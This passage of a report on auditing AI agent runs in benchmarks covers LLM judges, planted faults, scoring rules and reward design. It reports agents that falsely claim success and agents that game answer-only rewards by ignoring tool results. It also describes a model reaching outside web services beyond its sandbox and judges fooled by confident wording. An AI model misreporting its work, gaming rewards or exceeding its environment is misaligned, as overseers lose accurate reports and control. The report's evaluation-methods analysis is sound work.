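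A valid call can still be the wrong call, as the four faulty runs of the primes question show. This table applies the definitions of three of the measures to those runs, assuming that the reference sequence is a single Python call:

| Run | Exact match on tool names | TRACE's test for grounded steps | Replay of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Override | Passes | Fails | Passes |
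| No call | Fails | Fails | Depends on whether the task allows it |
| Two bugs | Passes | Passes | Passes |

All three miss the bugs in the two-bug run, which are visible only in the code. TRACE, by contrast, fails the override run even if the model added 29 to correct for its code stopping too early. It also fails the no-call run, which contains no mistake.

### Does step grading punish unusual methods?

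Grading the steps can penalise a good solution that the benchmark's designers did not expect, which is the main reason Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of calls. Researchers had already faced this problem in mathematics, where Uesato and colleagues gave their raters a reference solution to compare with, while Lightman and colleagues gave theirs only the correct final answer to avoid biasing them towards one path.

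Benchmarks with reference sequences mostly avoid the problem of several valid paths by choosing their tasks carefully. He and colleagues removed tools that did the same job as another and ignored the order of calls in parallel requests. Naik and colleagues dropped scenarios with several equally valid paths because they had led to inconsistent grading. These choices make the scores fairer on the remaining tasks but exclude the open-ended tasks on which agents are most likely to find an unexpected method.

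TRACE accepts any sequence of calls in principle. Kim and colleagues tested this on efficient runs that answered the same question and differed only in the order of their calls. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, TRACE scored 98.7 percent on average, compared with 77.3 percent for an earlier method called PIPA. The test doesn't show how TRACE handles a run that takes a different approach to the question.

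TRACE can also penalise caution. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, GPT-4.1 had already found the name of a café in its evidence but made another call to explore further, which lowered its efficiency. That call was unnecessary, but agents in Kaynar and colleagues' experiments rarely questioned incomplete data, and a score that discourages extra checks could make this worse.

Cao and colleagues' checks allow any method that follows the policy and reports the facts correctly. The checks depend on an explicit policy, and Cao and colleagues drop the two policy checks where no written rules exist. The judge is also given a list of the actions the benchmark expects, which may bias it against other valid actions. Part of the judge's validation has the same flaw, because it counted any action missing from that list as confirmation of an error.

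Rezaeian and colleagues give full credit to any sequence of valid calls but penalise trial and error, including harmless attempts such as the rejected call in the contact example. Also reporting the success rate after an invalid call partly makes up for this, since it shows which agents recover.

Grading only the end of a run can also fail an agent for using an unusual method. If the simulated customer had let GPT-5 complete the $186 booking, the database would have changed and tau-bench would have marked the run as failed, even though the airline's policy allows agents to book new flights.

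## How far can trace auditors be trusted?

Several of the step scores in the previous section come from an LLM judge, so they are only as reliable as that judge. Trace audits, which check the records of finished runs to see how the agent reached its answers, are likewise only as reliable as the auditor. The auditor can be a program with fixed rules, a language model or a person, and these differ in what they detect, how often they raise false alarms and what they cost.

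### Rules, models and people

A fixed rule takes almost no compute to apply and always gives the same verdict on the same trace. It can verify, for example, that every refund follows a successful eligibility check. But it detects only what its author thought of, and it can mislabel a step whose purpose depends on context. *AgentLens* (2026) uses rules to sort coding agents' steps by purpose. The rules matched the annotators' consensus on 93.8 percent of steps, but they could label a step as exploring the code when the agent was reopening a file to check its own edit.

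An LLM judge can read ordinary language and usually takes seconds per run. It can be precise on a narrow question, as Wang and colleagues' detector of leaked answers was. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three LLM judges with the majority view of three people on 200 samples from coding agents. The judges agreed well with people on specific checks, such as which files the agent had read. They agreed less well on whether the agent had followed its instructions, which requires tracking every action through a long log.

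Judges also sometimes give credit for work that never happened. *OmniStepBench* (2026) identified 143 positive scores that the record did not support, some because the judge mistook text that looked like a tool call for a real one. A second language model decided which scores were unsupported, and it reviewed only those that certain rules had flagged, so the count doesn't show how common the mistake is.

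People can follow an unfamiliar method and look up what they don't know, but they are slow. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates that labelling a trace for one benchmark took five people a combined 115 minutes or so, or $38 at $20 an hour. Checking another auditor's work is also slow. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) asked three data scientists to review only the errors that LLM judges had flagged, which took about 20 minutes per customer-service trace and 30 minutes per coding trace.

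The reviewers fully accepted 49 percent of the 1,131 flags. Another 26 percent pointed to a real error but explained it badly, and 25 percent were false alarms. False alarms made up 13 percent of Qwen3's flags and 16 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's at high reasoning effort, but 41 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's at low effort. Qwen3 was the most precise judge, but it correctly located only 216 errors, compared with 362 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort. Because the reviewers looked only at flagged steps, Pisupati and colleagues can't say how many errors every judge missed.

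### Faults with a known clean original

Measuring what an auditor misses requires traces whose faults are already known. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) provides 400 such traces from a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. A script first handles each request correctly: it verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues the refund or passes the case on, and replies. In 300 of the traces, a program then plants one of six faults and reruns the altered calls, so the tool results are genuine. Each fault appears in 50 traces, and the remaining 100 traces are clean.

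The tools don't enforce the procedure, so a refund goes through even if the agent skipped the eligibility check, and the customer gets the same reply as in the clean run. Four of the six faults leave the reply identical word for word.

Mohammadi tested Qwen2.5, a 14-billion-parameter model, in two roles. As a reply-only judge, it received the request and the final reply. As a step judge, it received the whole trace and instructions to check each step against the procedure. The other auditors included an eight-rule program and a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1.

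The usual measure of such auditors is recall, the share of faulty runs that they flag. But an auditor that flags runs at random also has some recall. Mohammadi therefore uses paired discrimination, which is the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on their clean originals. If $J(x)$ is 1 when the auditor flags run $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $x_i'$ is the clean original of faulty run $x_i$, then over $n$ pairs

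$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[J(x_i) - J(x_i')\right].$$

An auditor that flags every faulty run and no originals scores 1. One that flags 60 percent of each scores 0, because the faults made no difference to its verdicts. These are the results in percent, with paired discrimination in percentage points:

| Planted fault | Reply changed? | Rules: recall | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: paired discrimination | Step judge: recall |
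|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of the policy | No | 0 | 34 | 0 | 100 |
| Requested the policy for an invented product | No | 100 | 34 | 0 | 100 |
| Refunded without checking eligibility | No | 100 | 74 | 0 | 100 |
| Refunded an unauthorised amount | No | 100 | 76 | 0 | 100 |
| Stopped before finishing | Yes | 100 | 100 | +66 | 96 |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 0 | 50 | +16 | 18 |
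| None (clean runs flagged) | – | 0 | 33 | – | 0 |

The reply-only judge flagged 34 to 76 percent of the faults that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the clean originals just as often, so it detected none of the faults. This was certain in advance, because the judge received exactly the same text for the faulty and clean runs. The experiment shows that a judge's recall can be as high as 76 percent even when it detects nothing.

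The judge achieved its recall by flagging certain kinds of reply, whether or not the run contained a fault. It flagged 13 of the 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the item was non-refundable, the refund window had expired or the order belonged to someone else. It therefore scored highest on the faults that Mohammadi could plant only in refund cases. When Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that ran the model, recall on the four faults fell to between 20 and 26 percent, and paired discrimination was still zero.

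The step judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. But it caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises, and 8 of those 9 used the same sentence about a voucher. In one run it missed, the reply said the agent had cancelled a subscription, which no tool result mentioned. The judge went through all six steps, found each correct and passed the run, even though its instructions said the reply must assert only what the tool results support.

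A follow-up experiment varied what the judge saw and what it was asked to do separately. When Qwen2.5 saw the whole trace but was asked only about the reply, its paired discrimination was 0.69 on the four faults that left the reply unchanged, compared with 1.00 when it had to check each step. When asked only about the reply, it still caught every improper refund, but only 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups. When it saw only the reply, telling it to check each step didn't help.

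The 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 397 of the 400 traces, including every clean one. Its recall of 99 percent was the highest in the test, but its paired discrimination was about zero. Newer models can fail in the same way. When Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in physics solutions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 97 percent of the flawed solutions and 92 percent of the sound ones.

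Taking a majority vote of three step judgements also brought no measurable gain, mainly because the three usually missed the same invented promises. It raised the time per trace from about 10 to 30 seconds.

An extra rule requiring calls to follow the script's exact order would have caught all 50 repeated order lookups, with no false alarms on the clean runs. But when Mohammadi used Qwen2.5 as the agent, this rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original eight rules had passed, often because the agent had handed off the same case more than once.

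### How many flags are correct?

Even an auditor with good recall and few false alarms can produce many wrong flags if faults are rare. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of runs are faulty, and that the auditor flags a share $R$ of the faulty runs and a share $F$ of the sound ones. The share of its flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Mohammadi's step judge had a recall of 0.857 across all six faults. It flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but the 95 percent confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends up to 3.62 percent.

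Suppose 5 percent of 10,000 runs are faulty. The judge would flag about 429 of the 500 faulty runs. At a false-alarm rate of 3.62 percent, it would also flag about 344 of the 9,500 sound runs, so only about 55 percent of its flags would be correct. If 20 percent of runs were faulty, about 86 percent of its flags would be correct.

The 55 percent is a pessimistic limit, since every flag would be correct at the observed false-alarm rate of zero. Mohammadi would have needed more than 730 clean runs without a false alarm to be confident that at least 90 percent of flags were correct when 5 percent of runs were faulty. Only 9 percent of the reply-only judge's flags would be correct, given its recall of 61 percent and false-alarm rate of 33 percent.

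Recall can also change from one agent to another. With Qwen2.5 as the agent, the original rules found 13 faulty runs in 60, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking prompt flagged only 6 of them, although it had caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same series of tests. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues more generally that a judge's error rates depend on the traces it reads, so they can't be assumed to hold for a new agent. It recommends auditing a random sample of the new agent's runs, which seems sensible, though the paper hasn't yet tried its procedure on real agent evaluations.

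### Judges and confident wording

The seven early stops that the step judge missed all ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied this problem on a larger scale. It calls a run a false success if the agent claims to have completed a task but the database shows that it hasn't. A database check already marks these runs as failures. They are useful for testing whether a judge that reads the whole trace notices a claim that the tool results don't support.

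Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight model families on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. A program that searched the closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot" labelled 616 of the failures as false successes. These made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail, and 3 percent in telecom. A person checked 200 of the program's labels and agreed with 91.5 percent of them.

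The second set came from AppWorld, where coding agents do tasks in email, shopping and payment apps. Some of these agents report in a database whether they succeeded. In 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs with such a report (76 percent), the agent had reported success. The figure leaves out agents that always reported success when they finished.

Five LLM judges then read a sample of 295 τ²-bench runs, using several prompts. Advani measured how well they separated false successes from real ones by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.64, and scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken. On AppWorld, where the judges had to separate false successes from failures that the agent had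 admitted, the best result was 0.54.

Confident wording explains part of this. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the five judges rated runs with confident closing messages 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the outcome. Removing the closing message improved four judges' scores, but the best was still only 0.64, so the judges must have had other difficulties. All five are older models, and current ones may do better.

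Advani found that a simple classifier, trained on the words and word pairs in labelled runs, reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. It took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for an LLM judge. When each method flagged 10 percent of runs, the classifier found 72 percent of the false successes and the best judge found 13 percent.

The comparison at a 10 percent flag rate is unfair to the judge. For any auditor,

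$$\text{recall} \times \text{share of false successes} = \text{share of correct flags} \times \text{flag rate}.$$

Half of the classifier's flags were correct, which implies that about 7 percent of its test runs were false successes. For the judge, 58 percent of flags were correct, which implies that about 45 percent of its test runs were false successes. With that many false successes, even a judge whose flags were all correct would find only 22 percent of them if it flagged 10 percent of runs.

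AUROC doesn't depend on this share, so the classifier's lead there is more meaningful. But part of that lead may come from recognising telecom runs, which made up 44 percent of the successes and almost none of the false successes. Ranking the full set of runs by domain alone would give an AUROC of about 0.71. When Advani trained the classifier on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, every version scored 0.70 or less. The classifier therefore needs labelled examples from each new domain, and even then it is better suited to choosing runs for people to read than to grading runs without human review.

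### Should the auditor know the correct answer?

Anyone auditing the correct runs on a benchmark has the reference answers and could give them to the judge. Yeadon and colleagues tested whether this helps by having eight models judge each physics solution once without the reference answer and once with it. Having the answer raised the models' average balanced accuracy from 0.64 to 0.80. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed.

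Giving a judge the reference answer improved error-finding on solutions with a wrong answer, where the judge can compare the two answers without reading the argument. An audit of correct runs needs to find solutions with a correct answer and a false step. On the 24 solutions of this kind, the share flagged fell from about 52 to 44 percent with the reference answer, a change small enough to be chance.

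Models miss more flawed solutions when they are given a wrong reference answer. When the researchers told seven of the models that a flawed solution's wrong answer was correct, the share of these solutions that the models flagged was 39 percentage points lower than when they had no reference answer. Claude Fable 5, the best of the eight without an answer, went from flagging 83 percent of them to 19 percent. Since 16 of the 99 exam questions that the researchers reviewed closely had a faulty reference answer, it seems safer to have the judge check the steps before it sees the answer.

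### Do human auditors agree?

Researchers usually test LLM judges against human labels, which makes sense only if people agree with each other. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who rarely report errors will often agree by chance. Most studies therefore correct for chance with a measure such as Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance.

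Agreement between human auditors varies widely in four other papers from 2026: *Hippo* (2026), *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), *CodeTracer* (2026), and Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*. This table adds the figure from Pisupati and colleagues. The papers use slightly different versions of the measure, so small differences mean little:

| Source | What people had to decide | Agreement corrected for chance |
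|---|---|---|
| *Hippo* | How to label website runs that an automatic evaluator had accepted | 0.95 |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | Which step was the critical error, in customer-service runs | 0.91 |
| Pisupati and colleagues | Whether a judge's flag and explanation were right | 0.78 |
| *CodeTracer* | Which step was the critical error, in failed coding runs | 0.73 |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | Which step was the critical error, in longer runs with more code | 0.67 |
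| Zhou and colleagues | Which of 17 kinds of error a failed run contained | 0.47 |

Annotators agree less when traces are longer and labels are more detailed. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 93 percent of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 86 percent on whether the solution contained an error, and 43 percent on exactly where the first error was.

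The 0.47 corresponds to a raw agreement of 86.8 percent. Together, the two figures imply that chance alone would produce about 75 percent agreement, because most of the 17 errors are absent from most runs. An LLM judge agreed with these two people 88.0 percent of the time on average, slightly more than they agreed with each other. This makes the judge about as consistent as a person, but the two people disagree too often for the judge's agreement with them to show that it is right.

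### What the trace leaves out

Auditors can examine only what they are given, and some providers hide part of the trace. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, explains that these models produce "reasoning tokens" before they answer. OpenAI does not release the raw text of these tokens. Developers can get a summary, or an encrypted copy that they can send back to the model but can't read. But DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral were releasing their models' raw reasoning in March 2026, according to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026).

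A summary is an imperfect substitute for a model's raw reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns that summarising can remove doubts, changes of direction and corrections, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The paper did not measure how often this happens, because its experiments used models whose raw reasoning was available.

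Hidden reasoning matters more for some faults than for others. Mohammadi's rules caught every instance of four faults without using the agent's prose. In the crash run of the primes question, the error message is enough to identify the fault, but in the override run only the reasoning could show whether the model had corrected the 9 or ignored it.

Missing tool logs are a more serious problem. An auditor whose own harness runs the tools has a record of every call. If the provider runs web searches or code on its own servers, the auditor depends on whatever log the provider returns. An incomplete log makes it especially hard to judge whether the agent skipped a call. Under the labelling rules that Zhou and colleagues use, "missing evidence is not proof that the behavior was absent", and an annotator needs a complete trace before concluding that the agent skipped a necessary check.

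Even a complete trace records only what the model wrote, which may differ from what caused its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace valid if its steps are sound, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. An auditor can test validity by checking the arithmetic or replaying the tool calls, but neither check shows that the trace is faithful.

Correct answers with invalid written steps can become much more common as problems get longer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested a model on artificial school mathematics problems of increasing length. The written steps were invalid for 0.5 percent of the correct answers at 15 operations, 7.5 percent at 20 and 31.6 percent at 23. In those cases, either the errors did not affect the answer or the model worked out something it did not write down. Yet training on correct written steps had improved the model's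 accuracy on unfamiliar problems, so written steps can help a model even when they describe the solution poorly.

The opposite problem is harder to notice, because a valid trace can suggest that a tool call led to the answer when it didn't. In the clean run of the primes question, even a perfect auditor couldn't tell whether the model already knew the answer. Guo and colleagues found by ablation that agents often didn't need the tool results that a judge had credited as genuine contributions.

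## How should audited runs be scored, and when is the final answer enough?

Whether a correct run should still count towards the score after failing a trace audit depends on the claim the score is meant to support. For example, the crash run of the primes question is good evidence that the system can answer the question, but no evidence that the model can use Python.

### The case for grading only the answer

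The argument for ignoring the steps has three premises:

1. People use agents to get correct answers and care about the steps only as a means to that end.
2. Many tasks have several good methods, and a benchmark's designers can't list them all in advance.
3. Step graders make mistakes, and an agent can learn to satisfy them without doing better work.

If all three hold, grading the steps adds errors and penalises good methods without measuring anything that users want.

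The first premise is mostly true, but users want correct answers to their own questions, so a benchmark score is useful to them only as a prediction of how well the agent will answer those. Users also care about some steps in themselves, such as the identity check before a refund.

A run by Claude Opus 4.5 supports the second premise. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of an airline task in which the benchmark's expected response was to refuse to change a basic economy booking. The agent instead upgraded the cabin, then changed the flights. Anthropic considered this a legitimate solution, though an airline might consider it a loophole.

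However, a grader that checks only the outcome can still reject an unexpected method. DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, runs hidden tests on the finished code, and its designers often wrote those tests with a single solution in mind. When Anthropic reviewed failed runs by its model Claude Fable 5.1, it found that some of the rejected code was as good as the expected solution or more rigorous. Ignoring the trace therefore doesn't guarantee that agents are free to choose their method, because that freedom depends on a well-designed check of the outcome.

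The third premise is true, but agents can also pass answer graders without the intended ability, as the empty agent did on tau-bench. The premise is therefore a reason to choose whichever check is harder to pass by accident or by gaming, whether it grades the answer or the tool calls.

### Three claims a score might support

The argument works well for the claim that a system answers a given set of questions. The system includes its tools and harness, so it doesn't matter which part produced the answer. The final answer is enough here if the questions and reference answers are sound, which can't be assumed. Before using CritPt, a set of 71 research-level physics problems, Anthropic had experts correct the wording of 31 of them.

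Hiding the steps from the grader sometimes makes sense. On DRACO, a benchmark of long research reports, Anthropic had the agent write its report to a file and graded only that file, so that material from earlier tool results could not affect the grade.

For the claim that a model uses tools well, the final answer is not enough. A second run without tools helps, because the gap between the two scores sets a minimum for how many correct answers needed the tools. If $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the two scores, the share of correct answers that the model would have missed without tools is at least

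$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{A_{\text{with}}}.$$

The true share is higher if the tools also spoiled some answers. Anthropic published both scores for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, on several benchmarks. Here they are in percent, with the minimum share calculated from them:

| Benchmark | Without tools | With tools | Correct answers that needed tools, at least |
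|---|---|---|---|
| ArXivMath | 91.3 | 93.9 | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 60.9 | 65.0 | 6 |
| Chartography | 42.6 | 86.2 | 51 |

ArXivMath consists of research-level mathematics problems, and a score of 93.9 percent with tools is almost no evidence of how well the model used them. Chartography requires precise readings from specialised charts, and the model could crop the image and analyse it with code. At least half of its correct answers on Chartography needed the tools. But that doesn't show how many calls failed or how many results the model misread, so a claim about how well it used the tools also requires a trace audit.

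A third claim is that the performance will carry over to questions the model can't guess or remember. New questions test this better than a trace audit does, but only until they or their sources could be in the model's training data. In July 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on the 49 ArXivMath problems from June to avoid overlap with its training data. When Anthropic used the same problems for Mythos 5.1 in September, it could no longer rule out that the training data contained some of the papers they were based on.

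Another solution is to make the reasoning part of the answer. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants had to write proofs, so guessing a number would earn little. Anthropic had Opus 5 write four proofs for each of the six problems without tools, and accepted a proof only if three frontier models all judged it correct. All 24 passed. Human experts graded one proof per problem and gave each full marks. This kind of grading tests the reasoning without anyone having to audit a trace, but it takes more work than comparing two numbers and is possible only where the agent can write down a complete justification.

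### Four ways to treat a failed audit

Suppose that a share $A$ of an agent's runs is correct and that a share $f$ of those correct runs fails the audit. There are four main ways to score them:

- Leave the verdict alone and report $f$ beside the score.
- Re-mark the failed runs as wrong.
- Rerun the questions with the cause of the fault removed. Let $\rho$ be the share of reruns that give a correct answer and pass the audit.
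- Exclude the failed runs from the average.

The choice can change which agent comes first. In this invented example, 80 percent of agent X's runs are correct and 20 percent of those fail the audit, while 74 percent of agent Y's runs are correct and 5 percent of those fail. For both agents, three quarters of the reruns succeed. The scores are in percent:

| Treatment | Score | Agent X | Agent Y |
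|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | $A$ | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Re-mark | $A(1-f)$ | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| Rerun | $A(1-f) + Af\rho$ | 76.0 | 73.1 |
| Exclude | $A(1-f)/(1-Af)$ | 76.2 | 73.0 |

Agent X leads unless the failed runs count as wrong. After reruns, Y would lead if both agents succeeded on fewer than about 51 percent of their reruns.

Excluding runs gives the same score as rerunning them would if the agent did as well on the removed questions as on the rest. If faults tend to occur on hard questions, exclusion is likely to inflate the score. It also means each agent is scored on a slightly different set of questions. Exclusion makes more sense when the question is broken. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks because even the original program scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests. This criterion didn't depend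 on the agents, so the same tasks were dropped for every model.

Re-marking a passed run as a failure is fair when the fault itself disproves the claim being made about the agent. If the claim is that an agent follows the refund procedure, a refund without the identity check is a failure, even if the reply is good. When Cao and colleagues re-marked runs this way, two agents swapped places in the ranking on tau-bench's retail tasks.

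A similar rule changed the order of two Anthropic models on FrontierCode, a programming benchmark that tests whether a project could accept an agent's code without human edits. Any change to a file outside the task counts as a failure, even if the change is correct and helpful. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 passed more correctness checks as its reasoning effort increased, but it also made more unrequested changes. Its best score was 63.6 percent, compared with 64.9 percent for the older Fable 5. The rule is reasonable for testing whether code needs editing, but it would be a poor way to tell which model solves more programming problems.

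Rerunning is best when the environment caused the fault, as with a leaked answer, because the agent might have solved the question anyway. Fair scoring also requires rerunning wrong answers from runs with the same fault. Otherwise, the agent has to succeed twice to get credit for an affected question, while a failure on the first attempt is final.

After an improved search for leaks in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp runs, Anthropic reran some problems and re-marked others. It reran 11 problems for a team of agents, which solved eight of them again, and the team's score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Marking all 11 wrong would have given 85.94 percent, and excluding them 86.69 percent. For the best single-agent setup, Anthropic marked three newly flagged solutions wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent.

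These differences are tiny because the audit flagged fewer than 1 percent of the runs. On tau-bench, where between 27 and 78 percent of successes failed a check, how those runs are treated matters more than most differences between agents. The best default seems to be to keep the original score and publish the audited success rate beside it, so readers can choose the figure that fits their claim.

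### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

An audited success rate also has to allow for the auditor's errors. Suppose an agent makes 500 runs and 400 end in a correct answer, for a final-answer score of 80 percent. An auditor checks 100 of those 400 runs, chosen at random, and flags 15 as faulty. In earlier tests on runs whose faults were already known, this auditor caught 80 percent of faulty runs and wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean ones.

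If $\phi$ is the true share of faulty runs among the correct ones, the flags consist of faults caught and false alarms:

$$0.15 = 0.80\,\phi + 0.05\,(1 - \phi).$$

Solving for $\phi$ gives

$$\phi = \frac{0.15 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 13.3\%,$$

and the audited success rate is

$$0.80 \times (1 - 0.133) = 69.3\%.$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

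In this sample, about 11 of the 15 flags are probably right and 4 wrong, and the auditor has probably missed about 3 faulty runs. These errors nearly cancel out, so the uncorrected flags would give an audited success rate of 68 percent, close to the corrected figure. But the errors don't always cancel out. If the auditor had flagged only 6 runs, most of those flags would probably be false alarms, and the audited success rate would be 75.2 percent before the correction and 78.9 percent after it.

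The correction improves the overall score but doesn't identify which flags are wrong, so anyone re-marking individual runs still has to check them.

The estimate is also quite uncertain. With 15 flags in 100 runs, the long-run flag rate could plausibly be from 8 to 22 percent, which puts the audited success rate between about 62 and 77 percent. If the researcher audited all 400 correct runs and the auditor again flagged 15 percent, the range for the success rate would narrow to about 66 to 73 percent.

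These ranges assume the auditor's error rates are exact. If the 5 percent false alarm rate came from a test on 100 clean runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 2 and 11 percent. That uncertainty alone would allow an audited success rate anywhere from 67 to 75 percent.

Two agents audited on 100 runs each must differ by about 11 points before a researcher can be confident which is better. Small audits can reveal a serious problem with a benchmark, but they are rarely precise enough to rank leading models whose scores are a point or two apart. If an auditor flags faulty and clean runs at nearly the same rate, the denominator in the correction approaches zero and the result is useless.

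### What laboratories and testers publish

Laboratories do audit some runs, usually for one particular fault. Anthropic's procedure for Humanity's Last Exam with tools is a good example. Its September 2026 system card covers Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the model in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The agent could search the web, open pages and run code, and Anthropic took these precautions:

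1. It blocked the search tool and the page-opening tool from sources known to discuss the exam.
2. It let the agent open only web addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, for example in search results. In internal testing, a model that could open any address had been able to run its own code on outside web services, beyond the controlled environment.
3. It had another model, Claude Opus 5, review every transcript for answers that seemed to come from sources specific to the exam.
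4. It re-marked confirmed cases as incorrect.

The published 65.0 percent is therefore a success rate audited for only one fault, finding the exam's answers online. A run in which the agent ignored its search results and answered from memory would pass this audit.

The system card gives the final score, but its account of the exam omits how many runs the reviewer flagged, how many Anthropic re-marked, and the reviewer's error rate. These numbers could matter because Fable 5.1 leads Fable 5 by only 1.2 points with tools, or about 30 of the 2,500 questions.

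The auditor can also change between models. In July, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 to review Opus 5's transcripts, and in September it used Opus 5 to review Fable 5.1's. A better reviewer may find more leaks and so lower the newer model's score. Similarly, Opus 4.6's score on the exam fell from 53.1 to 53.0 percent when Anthropic improved its detection method and found three more cases. That correction is a good example for others because Anthropic published both scores and the number of additional cases.

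On BrowseComp, however, Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup. This was probably enough for the headline result, but the other setups' scores came from a weaker audit.

Independent testers have to make similar decisions about runs where a different model supplied the answer. Claude Fable 5 refused some benchmark questions because of its safeguards, and Claude Opus 4.8 could answer them instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a roundup of independent tests, reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers counted Opus's answers, and that its rank dropped significantly when they scored refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. Fable 5 refused 9 percent of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. Counting Opus's answers is fair when measuring what a customer gets, but not when measuring what Fable 5 itself can answer.

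### When the verdict becomes a training reward

Developers can also use a final-answer grader's verdict as a reward in training. Faulty routes to a correct answer then become a bigger problem, because training makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever it did in rewarded runs.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, examine this problem in search agents. Developers commonly train such agents with a reward of the form

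$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1 - \lambda) R_{\text{answer}},$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is for well-formed messages and tool calls, $R_{\text{answer}}$ is for a correct final answer, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If an agent searches, ignores the results and answers correctly from memory, it earns the same reward as an agent that used the results.

Ma and colleagues call this "tool-call hacking". By their definition, the agent earns high rewards with well-formed calls and correct answers, but its reasoning and actions don't depend on what the tools return. They expect such an agent to rely on one tool or a fixed pattern of calls, and to keep the same reasoning and answer when the tool results change.

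Their remedy, Proof-of-Use, gives every retrieved passage an identifier. After each tool result, the agent must state whether the result was helpful and cite the passages it relied on. Training then combines three kinds of reward:

- The citation reward for a step is +1 if the statement has the right format, is consistent with the citations, and cites only passages that exist. Otherwise it is −1.
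- The evidence reward tests whether the agent's judgement depends on the passages. If the agent called a result helpful, the program replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and rewards the agent if its probability of saying "helpful" falls. If the agent called the result unhelpful, the program inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise.
- The answer reward begins mainly as a judge's score for how well the cited passages support the answer. As the agent's accuracy improves, the weight shifts towards whether the answer is correct.

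For example, if an agent is 90 percent confident that a result is helpful but only 30 percent confident after the program replaces the cited passages, the evidence reward is 0.6. Replacing the passages is a small tool ablation during training.

The evidence reward has two weaknesses. It tests whether the agent's assessment of the evidence changes, not whether its answer does, so an agent could assess every passage accurately and still answer from memory. The inserted passage also doesn't have to be true, so the reward may teach an agent to rate plausible falsehoods as helpful.

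To test the method, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on two sets of questions and tested it on seven. The main comparison was DeepResearcher+, an agent with the same tools but only format and answer rewards. An LLM judge marked the answers, and these are the scores in percent:

| Benchmark | DeepResearcher+ | Proof-of-Use |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 67.4 | 78.0 |
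| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 82.1 | 89.6 |
| MuSiQue | 26.5 | 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 70.4 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 54.5 | 61.2 |

Proof-of-Use scored higher on all seven, by 7.2 points on average. Part of the gain may come from its preliminary training on example runs written by GPT-5. That training alone produced a much weaker agent, which scored 45.5 percent on HotpotQA, but it may have given the later training a better start. When the researchers removed the reward for supported answers, training became unstable and often collapsed.

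The new rewards also seem to have made the agent less easily distracted. When the researchers added an irrelevant tool in a test on the biomedical benchmark BioASQ, the score of DeepResearcher, which has fewer tools than DeepResearcher+ but the same kind of rewards, fell from 38.9 to 31.8 percent. The Proof-of-Use agent's score fell only from 45.6 to 43.9 percent.

There is less direct evidence that the ordinary rewards had produced tool-call hacking. DeepResearcher+ rarely opened a page, and web searches made up 94.6 percent of its calls. That fits the first symptom, but an agent that relies on one tool may still be using its results.

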